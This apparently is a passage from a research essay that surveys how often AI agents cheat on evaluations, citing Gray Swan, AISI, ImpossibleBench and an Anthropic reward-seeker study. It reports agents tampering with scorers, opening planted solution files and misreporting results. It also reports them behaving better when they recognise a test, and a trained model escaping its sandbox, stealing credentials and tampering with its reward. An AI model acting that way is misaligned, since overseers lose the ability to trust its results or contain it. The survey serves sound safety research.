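Models cheat at very different rates when nobody has told them to. In December 2026, Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios, with each variant run five times. It defined cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossing a boundary. Faisal reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

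The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance, but the order at the top is less certain. If each model had about 125 runs, 0.8% is one run and 4.1% is about five.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less variation in July. Its tests required models to find a hidden code in a simulated computer system while following stated rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, 2026) reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives each model's rate over 475 runs.

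| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |

These figures include unsuccessful attempts. AISI treats them as lower bounds, because the model that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

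The type of test affects which models look best. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* placed a folder containing the solution and the tests in the executor's workspace, with a note describing its purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files on 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 on 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 47.7%. Models opened them more often on harder tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%.

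The same researchers also ran four models on two other tests of gaming, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models gamed 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks on ImpossibleBench, the source of Vaid's faulty programming problems, but none exceeded 2% on EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 gamed the planted-folder tasks most often and ImpossibleBench least often. Claude Opus 5 was one of the four models with these high rates on ImpossibleBench, whereas the later Opus 5.5 always reported the fault in Vaid's version when it saw an accepted shortcut. The improvement might come from the model, Vaid's explicit instructions, or both.

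So a single percentage cannot describe how readily a model games its checks in general. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, but two months earlier AISI had found a different problem in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reports that the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

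### Models that recognise a test

A low rate may also mean that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a shortcut, then added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

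The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. Besides revealing the test, the line may have acted as a warning, since a model that reads that its behaviour matters could infer that the developer doesn't want shortcuts. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the line with one that forbids shortcuts without mentioning a test.

Other results from the same author suggest that Fable 5.2's low rates are only partly reassuring. On an unfinished benchmark of tasks where cheating is tempting, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, although the two models had the same rate in Gray Swan's tests. In some of these cases, which at first looked like grader mistakes, Fable had misreported the numbers used in its own code. It also exploited a weakness in a Terminal-Bench task that wasn't designed to test honesty.

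Anthropic's own audits suggest that its models are often aware of being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rates for the effect of awareness.

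OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its own tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Developers can get better evidence by auditing the model's ordinary work, which looks less like a test.

### Whether gaming carries over to a new verifier

Replacing a verifier that an executor has learned to game may not solve the problem. A trick that depends on a flaw in one program will usually fail against another, but the executor may still tend to look for flaws, or to form a belief about what the new verifier rewards and act on it. OpenAI calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. Experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI indicate that reinforcement learning can increase it.

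In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic deliberately produced an extreme case, described in *training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to game them. In new simulated tasks, it then broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

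The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no way to earn a high reward through misconduct, so the researchers' ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of the problem. Its written reasoning during the harmful actions expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly, which suggests that it had learned particular exploits and also a goal that carried over to new graders.

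Qi and colleagues used one model and chose environments with known flaws, so their study shows what can happen when developers leave gaming unchecked. It doesn't measure how much carries over from a normal training run, where developers try to find and remove such flaws. They regard their setup as a plausible stand-in for a run where developers don't do this.

A smaller experiment measured the ability to game a verifier separately from the tendency to do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 types they had not seen. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them, so the skill they had learned worked on new verifiers. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

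Gaming learned in training can also carry over to more harmful behaviour. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training a model to game tasks where doing so caused only minor harm. The model then gamed tasks with serious potential harm much more often.

Carry-over appears to be weaker without training and to depend on what the agent remembers. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents solved a problem where they could see an accepted shortcut, then a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. On the new problem, 70% broke the rules, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen the shortcut. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove much of the effect for an untrained executor, but it cannot undo habits that training has put into a model's weights.

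### Willingness and resistance

Like exposure, the rate at which gamed work gets through depends on how often the executor tries to game the verifier and how often it succeeds. Tests like Gray Swan's mainly measure the executor's willingness to try, while the earlier experiments that told models to cheat measured the verifier's resistance. The table gives invented figures for the share of all runs in which the verifier accepts gamed work.

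| | Verifier accepts 5% of gaming attempts | Verifier accepts 60% of gaming attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Executor tries in 1% of runs | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Executor tries in 60% of runs | 3% | 36% |

A well-behaved executor can make a weak verifier look strong because it rarely exploits the verifier's weaknesses. A developer who then switches to another model, or trains the same model further, may find that the verifier fails much more often. A strong verifier can also hide how often an executor tries to cheat, if the developer records only the attempts that succeed. Measuring how often the executor tries to cheat separately from how often those attempts succeed avoids both mistakes. But multiplying an attempt rate from one study by a success rate from another can mislead, because an executor that cheats unprompted may use different methods from one that researchers have told to cheat.

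Small rates also add up over long runs. If an agent games 0.8% of tasks independently, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 tasks is 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is 98%. Most of those attempts may fail, but if one succeeds and enters a shared record, other agents can copy it and push the rate above 0.8%.

Even an executor that never games its verifier can deliver errors that the verifier accepted. The retry calculation assumes only honest attempts and a verifier that makes occasional mistakes. If the shop's agent has a 1% chance of writing a complete patch on each attempt and keeps trying until the tests pass, two-thirds of the patches it delivers will be wrong.
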